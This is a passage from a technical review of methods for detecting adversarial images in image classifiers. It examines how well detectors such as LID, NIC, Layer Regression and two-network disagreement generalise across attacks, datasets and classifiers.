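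While developing the detector in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied principal component analysis to a late layer of an ImageNet classifier and examined the last components, which are nearly absent from clean images. Some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average on these components, and a test based on them alone separated adversarial from clean images with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li dropped the test because the last components contribute almost nothing to the classifier's decision, so an attacker who knew about the test could remove these deviations and still get the wrong label.

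### Faint and strong perturbations

Metzen and colleagues tested how well their side network, trained on one strength of an attack, detected the same attack at other strengths. On CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets of 1 to 4 brightness levels, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations did not work well on small ones. The results on their ten-class ImageNet subset followed roughly the same pattern.

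A toy detector shows why this might happen. Suppose that it measures the average squared noise in an image, that clean images score 0, and that it puts its threshold halfway between the two groups it was trained on. With training images altered by 4 levels per value, the adversarial score is 16 and the threshold is 8, so the detector misses any attack that changes values by less than about 2.8 levels. With training images altered by 1 level, the threshold is 0.5, and a 4-level attack exceeds it 32 times over. (Real clean images contain noise too, so a threshold that low would also cause false alarms.)

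Training on the faintest perturbations can fail. On the ImageNet subset, one detector trained on an L2 attack with a budget of 400 did no better than guessing. Spread evenly over the image, that budget would change each pixel value by about one brightness level. A detector trained on the same attack at three times the budget recognised the fainter version with 78% accuracy. The faint images were therefore detectable, and Metzen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty was in training the detector on them.

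More recent results on 32-pixel images show a similar asymmetry. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, treat features from five stages of a classifier as the words of a sentence and train a small text-classification network to label the sentence clean or adversarial. They trained one version on PGD with a budget of 0.02, on the 0-to-1 scale, and another with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. On CIFAR-100, with a 34-layer residual network as the classifier, the version trained on the smaller budget scored a ROC-AUC of 99.9% on the larger one, while the version trained on the larger budget scored 94.5% on the smaller one.

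The difference was much greater on DeepFool, which neither version had seen. The version trained on the smaller PGD budget scored 88.4%, and the one trained on the larger budget scored 71.7%. However, the two PGD settings may be less different than they appear. Both take ten steps of 0.002, which can move a value at most 0.02 from its starting point, so they differ only if the attack begins from a random point or the listed settings are incomplete.

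### From one algorithm to another

Metzen and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each of five attacks and tested each detector on all five. Besides FGSM and two versions of DeepFool, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps like PGD but without the random start. The table gives their results on the ten-class ImageNet subset. Each figure is the percentage of inputs the detector labelled correctly when half were clean and half adversarial, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is the average over the four attacks the detector was not trained on.

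| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L∞) | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L∞) | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 | 73 |
| BIM (L∞) | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 | 78 |
| BIM (L2) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 | 68 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 | 87 |

The test set had only 500 images and their adversarial counterparts, so differences of two or three points mean little. The larger differences show that the norm matters a great deal. Both BIM attacks follow the gradient of the same loss, but the detector trained on the L2 version recognised the L∞ version with only 61% accuracy. The two versions leave different noise because the L∞ version changes nearly every value by a similar amount, while the L2 version can change some values much more than others.

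Detectors trained on DeepFool did best on unseen attacks. DeepFool looks for a small change to the image, and a detector trained to find small changes may learn cues that attacks making larger changes also leave. This fits Metzen and colleagues' conclusion that detectors generalize to similar and weaker attacks.

Their CIFAR-10 results don't fully support this. Detectors trained on DeepFool did not detect other attacks well, although detectors trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool. Detectors trained on one norm's version of an attack also did well on the other norm's version, unlike the BIM detectors in the table.

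A detector may miss other attacks partly because of where the side network was attached. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues attached each detector to the classifier layer that gave the best results for its attack, which was a middle layer for FGSM and BIM and a later one for DeepFool. Their DeepFool detectors therefore read a layer that was less useful for the other attacks. On ImageNet, however, they attached every detector at the same place.

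Results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They retrained their detector on one stage of the classifier at a time, using the same attack for training and testing. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack was easiest to detect near the input, with an AUC of 99.96% from the image and 94.7% from the last stage. DeepFool was easiest to detect at the end, with an AUC of 95.0% from the image and 97.7% from the last stage. A detector trained on DeepFool would therefore gain from relying on the late stages, where AutoAttack is harder to detect.

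According to Metzen and colleagues, many different perturbations would fool the classifier on any given image, and a detector can work only if the attack selects among them in a regular way. The same detector can work on a second attack only if that attack selects perturbations similarly. This explanation doesn't specify which attacks are similar, which may vary with the classifier.

### The re-tests with a stronger attack

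Carlini and Wagner confirmed that Metzen and colleagues' side network detects FGSM with 99% probability. It did equally well against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixels that most affect the label. Against Carlini and Wagner's own L2 attack, it had a true-positive rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 28%.

Those two rates give 76.5% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The detector would do far worse in ordinary use, where most images are clean. If 100 of 10,000 images were adversarial, it would flag 81 of them and about 2,770 clean images, so about one flagged image in 35 would be adversarial.

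Carlini and Wagner call this detector "the best detector we were able to train", which suggests that they trained it on their own attack, so the 81% probably doesn't come from a test on an unseen attack. If so, it shows that some attacks are hard to detect even for a detector built to catch them. A detector trained only on FGSM would presumably have done no better, but the 81% doesn't measure that.

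In one test on MNIST, the detectors of Grosse and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues could both detect targeted attacks after training on untargeted ones. This is the easiest sort of generalisation, because the two kinds of attack are closely related and the same algorithm can produce either.

The filter-statistics detector of Li and Li is harder to judge because its re-test changed several things at once. The detector summarises the output of each convolutional filter by its extremes, quartiles and position along the principal components. After each layer, a simple classifier either accepts the image as clean or passes it to the next stage. Li and Li trained the detector on ImageNet photographs altered by L-BFGS, an early attack that uses numerical optimisation to find a small change. It reached 83% accuracy when protecting AlexNet and 91% when protecting the deeper VGG-16.

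Carlini and Wagner replaced the attack with their own, the photographs with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the classifiers with smaller ones. They also retrained the detector on the new attack. The detector's first stage alone had a true-positive rate of 62% and a false-positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10.

They also summarize the original result incorrectly, saying that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. The original paper reports that the first stage could identify more than 80% of the *clean* images without mistaking an adversarial image for a clean one. This is useful in a cascade because most clean images need no further checks.

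Li and Li trained their detector on L-BFGS images, and it scored higher on an attack it had not seen. With AlexNet as the classifier, its accuracy was 83.4% on L-BFGS images and 97.3% on images produced by a genetic algorithm. But the evolved images are abstract patterns that a network labels with high confidence, whereas adversarial examples are usually slightly altered photographs. Li and Li attribute the high score to how unnatural the evolved images look.

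They also report an AUC above 90% on DeepFool, with a third classifier. They trained the detector for that test on DeepFool images, so the result shows only that the method can be refitted to another attack.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A detector could look for a property that adversarial inputs share whatever algorithm made them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed one such property, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. LID describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point.

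The idea comes from geometry. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many points inside it. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many, and in m dimensions it gives 2ᵐ times as many. One can therefore count neighbours at two distances and work back to m. LID does this around a single point, in the limit of very small distances. If F(r) is the probability that another point lies within distance r, then

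LID = limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r → 0

In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

If a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID estimate is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the estimate is about 15, because nearly all the neighbours are close to the outer edge, as they would be in a high-dimensional ball. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so it can distinguish two points whose neighbourhoods are equally dense. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a clean point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but their LIDs are about 1.5 and 4.4.

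Adversarial images are expected to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change an image in any direction, including directions in which clean images hardly vary. The altered image then lies slightly outside the region that similar clean images occupy, and its nearest neighbours are likely to come from more than one such region.

The detector calculates the LID of an image at every layer of the classifier, each time comparing the image with a random batch of 100 clean images. This gives 26 numbers per image for the CIFAR-10 network. A logistic regression combines them into a single score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Calculating the LID values doesn't require any information about an attack, but the weights depend on the adversarial examples used to train the regression. The regression also trains on images with random noise,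 which it should learn to accept.

Ma and colleagues trained this detector on FGSM and tested it on other attacks on CIFAR-10. Nakka and Salzmann (2019) later repeated the experiment in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, which proposed their own detector. The table compares the results with those of LID detectors trained and tested on the same attack. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-b continues for a fixed number of steps.

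| Tested on (CIFAR-10) | Ma and colleagues: same attack | Ma and colleagues: trained on FGSM | Nakka and Salzmann: same attack | Nakka and Salzmann: trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.4 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| BIM-a | 82.5 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 66.6 |
| BIM-b | 99.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.9 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 66.1 |

The figures from Ma and colleagues are ROC-AUC percentages, not detection rates. Nakka and Salzmann don't label the unit in their table of unseen attacks, but its CIFAR-10 figure for FGSM matches one they report elsewhere as a ROC-AUC, so the rest are almost certainly ROC-AUCs too.

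In the first study, the detector trained on FGSM scored higher on BIM-b and Carlini-Wagner than on FGSM itself. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. But detectors trained and tested on the same attack did better still on those two. For Carlini-Wagner, training on FGSM instead lowered the AUC from 98.9% to 93.3%, so the proportion of clean-adversarial pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 1% to nearly 7%. For BIM-b, that proportion rose from 0.2% to 8.4%.

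In that study, Ma and colleagues chose k, the number of neighbours, for its average performance across all five attacks, including the four that the FGSM detector had not been trained on. The study is therefore not a strict test on unseen attacks, though the effect of this choice is probably small because they found that performance varied little with k.

The second study shows a much larger drop, about 27 points for Carlini-Wagner. The attacks were still detectable, since LID detectors trained on them scored 83% to 93%. The main difference between the studies may be the classifier. Nakka and Salzmann applied both the attacks and the LID detector to a network that compares parts of an image with learned visual prototypes, so the result may not hold for an ordinary convolutional classifier.

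Nakka and Salzmann were comparing LID with their own detector, so they had an interest in LID doing badly. They still write that it "generalizes well", which overstates their results. For each detector, they reported only the results for the training attack that generalized best to other attacks. This favours both detectors, because nobody knows in advance which training attack will work best against a new attack. They describe their own detector as "virtually unaffected" by new attacks, but on CIFAR-10 its AUC on FGSM was 99.97% when it was trained on FGSM and 86.9% when it was trained on BIM-a.

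LID also has trouble when the settings of a single attack change. Ma and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings and left tests of different attacker confidence levels to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) ran such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, and reported limitations when the confidence level varied. They also found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made with a different network. A detector can therefore do well against several algorithms and still fail when the attacker changes one setting or makes the examples with a substitute classifier.

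### When the cue is reversed

A detector with an AUC well below 50% does worse than chance, because it consistently ranks adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones.

Ma and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the dropout method of Feinman and colleagues, which measures how much a classifier's output varies when random units are switched off. Its AUC on BIM-b was 2.65% when they trained it on FGSM and 97.3% when they trained it on BIM-b.

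These two figures add up to almost exactly 100%. The detector uses only one number, the variability of the output, which separates both attacks from clean images but in opposite directions. It can learn only whether high or low values are suspicious. FGSM images tend to have more variable outputs than clean images, so a detector trained on FGSM learns to treat high variability as a sign of an attack. BIM-b continues after the label has changed and pushes the image far into the wrong class, where the output is more stable than it is for most clean images.

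The matching scores also show that the detector failed because of the rule it learned. The variability measurement itself separated BIM-b from clean images nearly perfectly. A detector that flagged both unusually high and unusually low values might catch both attacks, but it would raise more false alarms and would still miss an attack that stopped somewhere in between.

Wang and colleagues report a milder case on CIFAR-100. They tested eleven combinations of attack and strength and trained a detector on each. The table shows some of the AUC scores for the residual network. EAD, the elastic-net attack, is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

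| Trained on | FGSM (0.1) | PGD (0.02) | DeepFool | EAD | AutoAttack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (0.1) | 100 | 76.7 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 98.9 |
| PGD (0.02) | 99.8 | 99.5 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 99.8 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 34.8 |
| EAD | 100 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 48.0 |
| AutoAttack (8/255) | 100 | 91.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 | 100 |

The detector trained on DeepFool does well on every attack here except AutoAttack, where it scores 34.8%. Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD find AutoAttack almost perfectly, so the attack is not inherently hard to detect. A reversed cue may explain part of the failure, because DeepFool stops just past the class boundary while AutoAttack can go further. It can't explain all of it, since reversing the detector's ranking would raise the score to only about 65%. The late stages of the network, where DeepFool is easiest to detect, may also contain less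 evidence of AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues say their detector generalises well, with an average AUC above 90% in most cases. The figures support this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the residual network, the detector trained on DeepFool averaged 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the averages obscure large differences between attacks. The detector trained on FGSM averaged 90.0% over all eleven attacks, including FGSM itself, but scored only 59.2% on EAD.

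An attacker doesn't choose among attacks at random, so a row's lowest score matters more than its average. By this measure, PGD with a budget of 0.02 was the best training attack for that network, with a minimum of 84.1%. DeepFool training had the lowest minimum of all eleven, although it was the best choice on both of the other datasets. Metzen and colleagues also found that results for DeepFool differed between datasets. These differences suggest that no single attack is always the best to train on.

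### Which attacks are close relatives?

A detector's score on an unseen attack is weak evidence that it generalizes unless that attack differs from the one used in training. PGD and BIM are repeated versions of FGSM, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD, so a detector trained on PGD and tested on FGSM, BIM and AutoAttack has been tested mostly on attacks similar to its training attack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner differ more from PGD because they look for a small change instead of using up a fixed budget. JSMA differs even more because it changes a limited number of pixels.

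Six of the eleven attacks that Wang and colleagues tested are FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack at different strengths. A detector trained on one of these six is therefore also tested on five others from the same family, which raise its average.

Attacks with similar algorithms are not always equally easy to detect. EAD is a modified form of Carlini-Wagner, yet on CIFAR-100 with the residual network, the detector trained on FGSM scored 100% on Carlini-Wagner and 59.2% on EAD. The gap is probably due to the size of the perturbations. Wang and colleagues say that Carlini-Wagner needs relatively large ones and that EAD achieves the same success with smaller ones. Carlini-Wagner has a reputation for small perturbations, so their Carlini-Wagner images may have been unusually easy to detect.

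Whether a detector trained on one attack also catches another can depend on the classifier. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-100 with a different classifier, Inception-V3. The detector trained on PGD at 0.02 had scored 100% on AutoAttack with the residual network but scored only 57.5% with Inception-V3, even though AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD. The score of the detector trained on DeepFool rose from 34.8% to 73.5%.

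Training on several unrelated attacks, the obvious remedy, may help some models more than others. Wang and colleagues recommend combining detectors trained on DeepFool and PGD when there are many classes. With the residual network, each would catch attacks that the other tends to miss. With Inception-V3, neither the DeepFool detector nor the one trained on PGD at 0.02 exceeded 74% on AutoAttack at 8/255, though the one trained on the larger PGD budget reached 92.4%. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each of the two wrongly rejects 5% of clean images and the system rejects any image that either one flags, the system may wrongly reject up to 10%.

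All these attacks were designed without the detector in mind. An adaptive attack is the hardest unseen attack to detect, because the attacker can design the perturbation to leave out the features the detector relies on.

### Detectors built from clean images

A designer can try to avoid the problem by training the detector only on clean images, so that it learns what they are like and rejects anything unusual. Such a detector can't overfit to FGSM, but it still detects only attacks that change what it measures.

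The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the most general version of this idea. It is the distance used in the batch test of Grosse and colleagues. The test needs a function k(x, y) that is large when two images are similar and falls towards zero as they become more different. For images x and x′ from the first set and y and y′ from the second,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

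If the sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across sets as within them, and the three terms cancel out apart from chance variation. If the distributions differ, images are more alike within a set than across sets on average, and the result is positive. With a suitable k, the exact MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in theory it can detect any attack that changes the distribution of images, even if the attack is unknown.

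The test nevertheless failed on CIFAR-10 in 2017, even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner point out that the exact quantity is impractical to compute, so the test relies on an approximation. A rough calculation suggests a further difficulty when k compares raw pixels. If two unrelated photographs differ by about 0.3 per value on the 0-to-1 scale, the squared distance between them is about 280. The adversarial changes had an average L2 size of 0.169, which adds about 0.03 to that squared distance if the change is unrelated to the difference between the photographs. The attack therefore alters the squared distance by about one part in 10,000, and chance differences in what the photographs show are probably much larger.

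Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. An obvious modification is to compare internal features instead of pixels, because an attack that changes the label must change the late features substantially. But choosing which features to compare again requires an assumption about what attacks disturb. A batch test also needs a batch of suspicious images, and one altered image among thousands of clean ones provides very little evidence of an attack.

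Detectors that classify single images without training on adversarial examples have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested two for comparison with their own detector. The first, PNDetector, is trained to distinguish clean images from their negatives, in which every pixel value is inverted. Although its training included no attacks, its performance varied more between attacks than that of most detectors trained on them. On CIFAR-10 with the residual network, its AUC was 97.8% against Carlini-Wagner but 33.8% against AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, its AUC against PGD at 8/255 was 13.3%.

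BEYOND, the other detector, compares an image with slightly altered copies of itself, using a network that learned its features without labels. A clean image should have features close to those of its copies and get the same label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BEYOND scored 90.6% against FGSM and 95.6% against AutoAttack. These scores are lower than the best supervised ones but vary much less between attacks than PNDetector's. The comparisons come from a paper that proposes a rival detector, and PNDetector ran on different software with a different attack library, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

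Even a detector that trains only on clean images may owe some of its performance to adversarial ones, because its designer often chooses settings, such as how many neighbours to compare or how much noise to add, that work best on known attacks. Wang and colleagues tuned the existing detectors using validation images for each attack. For LID, the best number of neighbours on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20 for JSMA to 80 for DeepFool, and on CIFAR-100 from 10 for PGD to 90 for AutoAttack at 0.02.

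Nobody can tune a detector this way for an attack they haven't seen. The scores in that comparison show how well each existing detector can do when its owner already knows which attack is coming, but a deployed detector would need one setting for all attacks. A designer can avoid tuning to a particular attack by fixing every setting on clean images before testing any attacks, as is possible for the threshold in feature squeezing.

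## Can a detector be separated from the classifier it protects?

An image is adversarial only in relation to a classifier that mislabels it. For almost any slightly altered photograph, someone could build one classifier that mislabels it and another that doesn't, so the set of adversarial images to detect depends on the classifier. A detector that never uses the classifier may find signs of tampering, but it can't determine whether the classifier mislabels the image.

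Suppose that an attacker alters a photograph of a truck to fool network A. Network A now labels it "ship", while network B, which has learned the same classes, still labels it "truck". Three kinds of detector would respond as follows if each worked perfectly:

| What the detector reads | Protecting A (wrong label) | Protecting B (right label) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pixels | Flags the image | Flags the image |
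| The protected network's features | Flags the image | Accepts the image |
| The labels from both A and B | Flags the image | Flags the image |

The pixel detector has to give the same answer in both columns because its input is the same. The detector that compares labels can show that one network is wrong, but not which one.

Whether flagging the image for B is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose. Under Croce and Hein's definition, the image is not adversarial for B, so flagging it is a false alarm. If B reads road signs for a car, the car loses useful information when the detector rejects a sign that B read correctly. If B screens uploads to a website, the website's owner may want to know about tampering even when it doesn't fool B.

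Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. If so, a detector with no access to the classifier must rely on looser regularities, such as the noise attack algorithms tend to leave and the weaknesses similarly trained networks tend to share. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) instead uses the mismatch that every successful attack produces between what the image visibly shows and the label the classifier gives it, but a detector can't check for this mismatch without the classifier's label.

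### Why feature detectors depend on one network

A detector that reads a classifier's internal features is built for a certain number of them, from certain layers and with certain typical values. The four main stages of ResNet18, a common image classifier, produce 64, 128, 256 and 512 features after each feature is averaged over the image. Four comparable stages of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, produce 24, 32, 96 and 1,280. A detector built for the first network can't take the second one's features as input.

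Two networks with the same design can't necessarily share a detector either. The order of the features within a layer arises by chance during training, so the seventeenth feature may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other. A detector trained on the first network to flag high values of that feature would then be flagging wheels in the second.

Two methods show what refitting a feature detector to each new network requires. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019; not the group that proposed local intrinsic dimensionality) describes two ways an attack can disturb a network. The attack may activate an unusual combination of units from one layer to the next, or activate the usual units but give them unusual values.

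NIC fits a one-class support vector machine to each layer to catch unusual values. This method learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, here the layer's activations on clean images. Unusual combinations are harder to check because one of the networks has a layer with 802,816 units, too many to model directly. NIC therefore cuts the network off after each layer and attaches a new output layer, which predicts the class from the features available at that point. Another one-class model learns which pairs of predictions from neighbouring layers are normal. If the classes are bird, bat and dog, an early layer might well predict "bat" and the next one "bird", since both animals have wings, but "dog" followed by "bird" would be suspicious. A final one-class model combines the results from all the layers.

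NIC is trained only on clean images. Ma, Liu and colleagues tested it with 11 attacks and 13 networks. They ran the gradient-based attacks on nine of the networks, and on the other four they ran only attacks that add visible content, such as patches, specks of dirt or changes in lighting. Detection rates were mostly above 90%. The false-positive rate was at most 4.2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but in the gradient tests on ImageNet it ranged from 7.2% with MobileNets to 14.6% with ResNet50, even though NIC was refitted to each classifier.

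*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) uses a simpler check called Layer Regression. It trains a small network, on clean images only, to predict a classifier's late features from some of its early ones. An attack changes the early features slightly but the late features a lot. In the truck example, the small network would still predict the late features of a truck, but the classifier's actual late features would be closer to those of a ship. The detector flags an image when the mean squared error of the prediction exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

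Mumcu and Yilmaz offer a proof that attacks change the last layer more than the first, but it assumes that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, which is most of what needed proving. Their measurements are better support. They report 672 combinations of two datasets, six classifiers, seven attacks and eight defences, of which 84 test Layer Regression and the rest test its rivals. Layer Regression's average ROC-AUC was 98.2% on ImageNet and 97.0% on CIFAR-100, and its lowest score was 84.6%. Three of the six classifiers were transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and are built very differently from convolutional networks, so the method works on unusually varied designs. The attacks were less varied. All seven follow gradients within a limit on the change to each pixel value, and none searches for the smallest change that works, unlike DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

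Refitting Layer Regression also takes more than clean images, because someone has to choose which early layers it reads. On CIFAR-100 with DeiT, one of the transformers, the detector scored 86.7% against PGD when it read layers 5, 6 and 7, but 75.1% when it read layers 8, 13 and 17, which Mumcu and Yilmaz used for the same transformer on ImageNet. They compared the options for CIFAR-100 by testing them on PGD and one other attack, and the scores for the chosen layers appear unchanged in the main results. The owner of a new classifier would therefore need some attacks to repeat the selection.

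### Detectors that never consult the classifier

Moitra, Kim and Panda took the opposite approach in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*. Their detector is a separate network with three convolutional layers and about 5,900 parameters. It uses neither the protected classifier's features nor its outputs, during training or afterwards. The detector judges an image by a quantity they call energy, which is the average absolute value of a layer's outputs:

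E = (1 / chw) · Σ |Z|

Here Z stands for the individual outputs, c for the number of channels in the layer, and h and w for the height and width of each channel.

An untrained network gives clean and adversarial images slightly different energies, but the difference is too small to be useful. Training enlarges it one layer at a time. The first layer learns to give clean images an energy near 0.1 and adversarial images an energy near 0.9, with a penalty for the squared distance from these targets. Its weights are then fixed, and the second layer learns to separate the same images further, with targets of 0.1 and 1.3, followed by the third with targets of 0.1 and 2.3. Faint attacks whose energies overlap with those of clean images after the first layer can be distinguishable after the third. Moitra and colleagues then run 200 clean images through the finished detector and set the threshold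 at the energy that 95% of them stay below.

Training the detector still requires adversarial images made by attacking a classifier, but that classifier can be a stand-in for the one being protected. In one test on CIFAR-100, Moitra and colleagues trained the detector on PGD images made with VGG16 and tested it on images made with ResNet18. They report an AUC of 98% on FGSM and on PGD at 8/255, 92% on an L2 version of PGD, and 75% on Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. With MobileNet-v2 in place of ResNet18, the AUC on Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack was 79%. The choice of attack therefore made far more difference than the choice between these two networks. There is no result for this detector on new images made with VGG16, so it is unknown how much changing networks lowers the AUC.

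These AUC scores are probably averages of the true-positive rate and the share of clean images accepted at one threshold. They change when the designer's threshold does, whereas a true ROC-AUC doesn't depend on that threshold. When the detector rejects 5% of clean images, such an average can't exceed 97.5%, which rounds to 98%, the highest score reported. On this reading, a score of 75% means that the detector caught about 55% of the attacks. The score of 50% on FAB, the attack that searches for minimal changes, means that it flagged altered images no more often than clean ones.

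Another of the paper's tests shows the difference between detecting tampering and detecting errors. The protected classifier was VGG19, and the detector was trained on attacks on ResNet18. VGG19 mislabelled 95% of the PGD images made with VGG19 itself at a budget of 4/255, but only 54% of those made with MobileNet-v2 at the same budget. Some of the errors on the MobileNet-v2 images may have had nothing to do with the attack, because VGG19 mislabels 41% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The detector scored 97% on both sets. It let through none of the mislabelled images, which is what the owner wants, but it must also have rejected nearly all of the altered images that VGG19 labelled correctly.

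It also scored 98% on images with random Gaussian noise, which isn't designed to fool any network. VGG19 misclassified 77% of these noisy images, so rejecting them was reasonable. But a detector this sensitive to noise might also reject grainy photographs that the classifier would label correctly.

A detector can also use features from a different network than the classifier it protects. The owner can then replace the classifier and keep the network that supplies the features. *USAD* (2026) tests this approach, using ResNet-18 features to detect images made to fool other networks, including a Swin Transformer. According to the paper, its methods remain highly effective whichever network the attacker targeted. But they examine images in sets of 50, so the result is stronger evidence that attacks on one network can be detected from another's features than that such a detector could screen images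 one by one.

### Disagreement between two networks

Comparing two classifiers' outputs is a way to look for errors without reading either one's internal features. *Feature Squeezing* summarises the reasoning, which is that one adversarial example may not fool every network. If the two classifiers nearly always agree on clean images, a disagreement suggests an attack on one of them.

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, trained pairs of dissimilar networks with similar accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16 and ResNet50, which classified 92.5% and 92.0% of the test images correctly. They then trained a support vector machine to classify images as clean or adversarial from the ten class probabilities that each network gives. They made each adversarial image by attacking only one of the two networks,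 chosen at random.

This detector transferred well between attack algorithms. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on FGSM, BIM, JSMA or DeepFool were 89% to 93% accurate on the other three. The probabilities don't show what the noise looks like, so the detector can't overfit to it. Any attack that changes one network's label but not the other's also produces a similar pattern in the probabilities. Transfer was less consistent on MNIST, where a detector trained on FGSM was 78% accurate on JSMA. Detectors trained on blurred images did worse and were 67% to 80% accurate on the four gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, perhaps because blur affects both networks.

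Monteiro and colleagues may have overestimated their detector's performance because of how they made the attacks. They increased the distortion of each image only until the chosen network made a mistake, reasoning that images close to the original are harder to detect. That is true for detectors based on noise, but theirs is based on disagreement between two networks. An image that barely fools one network is probably the easiest case for such a detector, because it is unlikely to fool the other as well. An attacker willing to distort the image more could aim for a mistake that both networks share.

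Attacks designed to transfer to other networks do seem harder to detect. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their earlier detector, VLAD, which compares the classifier with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For one transformer classifier on CIFAR-100, VLAD had an AUC of 72.1% against BIM and 58.7% against ANDA, which is designed to transfer. VLAD's average over all classifiers and attacks fell from 89.3% on ImageNet to 76.5% on CIFAR-100, and Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest that the attacks may have fooled CLIP too.

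A second objection is that two networks can disagree about a clean image. The accuracy figures for VGG16 and ResNet50 show how much this could matter. A detector that rejects every image on which their labels differ would reject 7.5% + 8.0% = 15.5% of clean images if the networks always made their mistakes on different images, and as few as 0.5% if they made nearly all the same mistakes. A detector that also uses the probabilities can ignore some hesitant disagreements, but it still faces a trade-off. Very different networks are harder to fool together but disagree more often on clean images, while networks with very similar mistakes are likely to share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

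Designers have tried to control this trade-off through training. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) pairs the classifier with a network that learns which images are similar instead of learning class labels directly, in the hope that few attacks will transfer between them. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains several networks together, rewarding them for correct labels on clean images and penalising them for agreeing on randomly perturbed ones. Disagreement on random noise doesn't guarantee disagreement on attacks. Monteiro and colleagues quote published CIFAR-10 figures in which this ensemble caught 99.8% of FGSM images but 48.8% of BIM images and 42.6% of DeepFool images.

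A comparison detector needs only the classifier's outputs, so the owner can replace the classifier with one of a completely different design. But the new classifier will disagree with the second network on a different set of clean images than the old one did, so the owner has to reset the threshold or retrain the support vector machine. Every image also has to pass through two networks.

### Moving a trained detector to a new classifier

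If a feature detector can't use a new network's features, the owner could try converting them into the form it was trained on. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) take a detector trained for one backbone and try to keep most of it when the backbone is replaced.

The detector takes features from four stages of the classifier, from early to late. It averages each feature over the image and converts each stage's features into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. Each backbone has its own conversion, but the result is always four nodes of the same size.

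The four nodes form a graph whose links are weighted by the nodes' similarity. In a graph of only two nodes with a similarity of 0.5, each node's weight would be 80% on itself and 20% on the other. If an attack reduced the similarity to zero, all of each node's weight would be on itself. The detector recomputes these weights for every image, so they carry information about how the stages relate. It then updates each node's numbers twice, using a weighted mix of all four nodes. A small network takes the final nodes, the link weights and a measure of how much linked nodes differ, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

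Vashagh and Razavi-Far first train all of this on clean images and PGD images for the old backbone. They then freeze the graph part and the small network behind it. For the new backbone, they train fresh conversions into nodes, plus a correction for each one:

corrected node = new node + 0.1 · tanh(R(new node, old node))

The old node comes from running the same image through the old backbone, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each of the new node's 128 numbers by at most 0.1. These numbers are typically around 1 in size, so the correction can adjust the new node by roughly a tenth but can't replace it with the old one.

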